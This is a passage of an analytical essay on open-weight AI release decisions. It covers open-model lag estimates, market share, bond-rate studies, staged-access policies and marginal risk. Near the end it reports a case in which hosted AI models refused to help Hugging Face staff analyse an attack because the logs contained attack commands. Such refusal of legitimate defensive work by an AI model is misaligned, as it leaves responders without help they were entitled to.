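With an average wait of four months, p passes 0.7 after about 4.8 months and 0.8 after about 6.4. With an average wait of seven months, p passes those levels after about 8.4 and 11.3 months. Safety evidence of that value would therefore justify waiting about seven weeks longer in the first case and about twelve in the second. In practice, p can also jump in a day, as it did for DeepMind when Baker's group published RoseTTAFold.

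Some customers stay with a product they know, so the assumption that exclusive income falls to nothing is too pessimistic. If the developer would keep a fifth of that income after an equal open model appears, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.7 to 0.875. If it would keep three-tenths or more, release never pays better than keeping the model at these values, however many open models exist.

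The rule leaves out several other things:

- The benefit b depends on p too. A model attracts less attention if people can already download five like it.
- A developer can release a model and still earn money from it through licence terms, or release a weaker sibling and keep the full income from its best model.
- Release is permanent, so a developer that is unsure about m, b or the danger has a further reason to wait.
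- The harm and benefit to other people count only as far as they affect the developer.

### How soon an equal open model arrives

Testers usually estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. Attacking one network required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

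The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, early 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
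| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open models look better on public tests than they really are, perhaps because the questions or close copies of them got into the training data. Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate of how long open models take to catch up. It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

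AISI warned that its average did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later set a new record for open models but was still far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

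These lags measure how long it takes for an open model to match the best model. A developer further back may face an equal open model from the start. Epoch AI's index gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8 and gives 145.8 to an open model that Alibaba had released 11 days earlier. The margins of error overlap, but p was probably close to 1 for OpenAI before it released gpt-oss-120b. Meta's Muse Spark scores 155.1, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, the best open model of April 2026, and 159.4 for the closed GPT-5.5 Pro. Meta therefore had more to lose by releasing weights in April than OpenAI had with gpt-oss, though less than the leading laboratories.

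### What customers still pay for closed models

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models. According to MIT Sloan, they found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run. Closed models still handled nearly 80% of the tokens despite the price difference, which supports the assumption that a closed model's developer keeps some income after a similar open model appears.

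Customers then seem to have shifted toward open models. The investor Tunguz reported that these models handled 69.1% of OpenRouter's classified tokens by June 2026. Token share is a poor measure of income, though. If open models still cost 87% less per token, closed models would receive about 78% of the spending with only 31% of the tokens. OpenRouter also attracts developers who switch easily, so the rest of the market will probably move more slowly.

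The price difference depends heavily on which models one compares, and the largest open models are expensive to run whoever owns them. By Tunguz's figures in July 2026, the median leading open model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. With a 15% discount, closed models' share of spending in the same calculation falls to about 34%.

AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At advertised prices, a task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another pair, a task cost $12.50 with the slightly older Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost per task is a more useful measure than price per token because a weak model may use far more tokens to finish the same job.

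Interconnects argues that closed laboratories earn the most from high-end knowledge work, where customers will pay a lot for the best agent. If so, m is large for the leading model and falls quickly once a better one appears. A developer would then keep its best model closed and lose little by releasing an older one.

### How bond markets reacted to open and closed releases

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. The study covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It measures how interest rates on US government bonds moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that long-term rates fell around releases, but nearly all the models in it were closed.

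Long-term interest rates may reflect beliefs about AI because they depend on how much people want to save. Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects the world to end. In theory, either belief should push rates up, because lenders would demand more interest.

Rates on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around releases of open ones. If the study's assumptions hold, a difference this large (0.27 to 0.30 points) would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and using only data from 2023 and 2024, it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

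Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese. Björkegren therefore grouped the releases by test score, distance from the best model, and whether forecasters had changed their predictions for AI, and grouped the open ones by country. None of these groupings explained the pattern as well as openness did. The result also held when Björkegren left out individual releases or used shorter and longer periods.

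The study's main weakness is its small sample of 47 releases, many of which overlap in time. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, so a typical day falls into about two windows. The statistical method separates overlapping effects only by assuming that they add together. It also assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves interest rates. In a sample this small, a few coincidences with inflation figures or central bank decisions could affect the results.

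Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest, or that investors may expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. In the study, shares in American technology companies also seemed to do worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, which would fit the idea that free models reduce m. Those results are too noisy to rely on, and the difference disappears for the S&P 500 in the full sample.

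### Who withholding delays

A developer's calculation can differ from society's in either direction. Commey points out that a company may keep a model closed to protect its subscriptions even if public defenders would benefit from it. It may also release a model to weaken a competitor while other people bear the cost of misuse. Commey's model therefore ranks release policies by their total effect on society. It makes some strong assumptions:

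- The laboratory keeps to the policy it announces.
- While the model is restricted, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders find substitutes independently of each other.
- A substitute is either good enough or useless.
- Skilled attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter many opportunists.

The LLaMA leak shows how the second assumption can fail, since one torrent gave attackers and defenders the same model at once.

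If a group finds substitutes at rate λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model at that point adds the same fraction of the model's full usefulness to the group's expected ability. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, a release after one year would add about 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Opportunists, who would hardly ever find a substitute themselves, would gain nearly 100%.

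Release can therefore help defenders more than skilled attackers and still do harm overall. The outcome depends on how much damage opportunists do, how well defenders turn access into protection, and how serious the permanent consequences are. Commey assigned values to these factors and scored four policies. The last column of the table shows how often each policy scored highest, and so best, when Commey varied 13 of the values across 2,048 combinations.

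| Policy | Score with the starting values | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, everyone later | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights at once, with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights at once, with few safeguards | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Each percentage is the share of combinations of values in which a policy came out best, not the chance that the policy is right. When Commey allowed the values to vary more widely, hosted or gated access came out best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as open weights with safeguards at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, the share for hosted or gated access dropped to 7.7%. The model shows which facts would determine the best policy, but nobody has measured most of them.

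Its most practical result is about head starts for defenders. With the starting values, the best head start is 1.72 years, which gives selected defenders about a 72% chance of protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. But if defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would barely improve on that. A developer that delays a release to help defenders should therefore check how fast they are repairing their systems.

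### Thinking Machines' case for widening access in steps

Thinking Machines proposes basing each decision about access on evidence about both the model and the world around it. The company tests which harmful tasks a model can do, how easily people could use it for them, and what happens when someone removes the safeguards. It also asks whether defenders are ready, for example whether organisations can repair flaws early and catch attacks in progress. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

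Defenders learn to cope with capable models by using them, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The company would start with monitored hosting, hosted fine-tuning and access for approved defenders. These stages have to be short, because defenders gain little from practising on a model that is already outdated.

The company applied its tests to Inkling, which it released with open weights in July 2026. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company thought it important that a model's dangerous abilities not exceed those of existing models, but did not consider this sufficient. It therefore also examined whether Inkling's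 handling of images and sound, or its ease of use, might make harmful abilities more accessible.

Inkling was an easy model to release, since Thinking Machines says it was not among the most capable. The decision will be harder for a model that is better than every open one. The company has not promised to open all its models, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that it may decide case by case. Murati, its founder, was at OpenAI when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in open models because it sells a service for fine-tuning them.

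*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also recommends that developers widen access only as they demonstrate safety. The Chinese company Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3. Approved security partners tested the model first, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI helped write. Z.AI then offered an API and published the weights last.

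### Whether one more open model still adds risk

Thinking Machines, like OpenAI with gpt-oss, judged its release mainly by what it added to the models people could already download. Critics object that another model can add risk even if it is no better than the rest. Models fail in different ways, so an attacker whose request defeats ten of them may succeed with the eleventh. Suppose, as an illustration, that each model has an independent 5% chance of being able to help with a particular attack. The chance that at least one of n models can help is

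1 − 0.95ⁿ

With ten models it is about 40%, and an eleventh raises it to 43%, a smaller increase than the 5 points the first model added. If all the models had the same abilities, the eleventh would add nothing. Real models fall between these two cases, because developers train them on much of the same text but in different ways. A new model can also reach more people by running on cheaper hardware.

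Supporters of open release reply that withholding one more model leaves attackers with the others and takes a tool away from everyone else. Commey describes a case from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The case shows that a hosted model's safeguards can hinder people responding to an attack, though Commey cautions that it is one incident, without a controlled comparison.

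Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. An experiment Epoch AI reported in October 2026 supports Papadatos's point about speed. It found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

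The reply is strongest when attackers already have an equally useful model and the new one is no easier to use, and much weaker for the first open model with a particular dangerous ability. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, calling open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and saying it has never advocated a ban on open weights. This doesn't settle the hard cases, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

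Because small additions can accumulate, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of successive releases and adjust their limits. A developer has little incentive to act on such a review if others do not. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The company that holds back then gives up the benefits of release, and the public may still face the danger.
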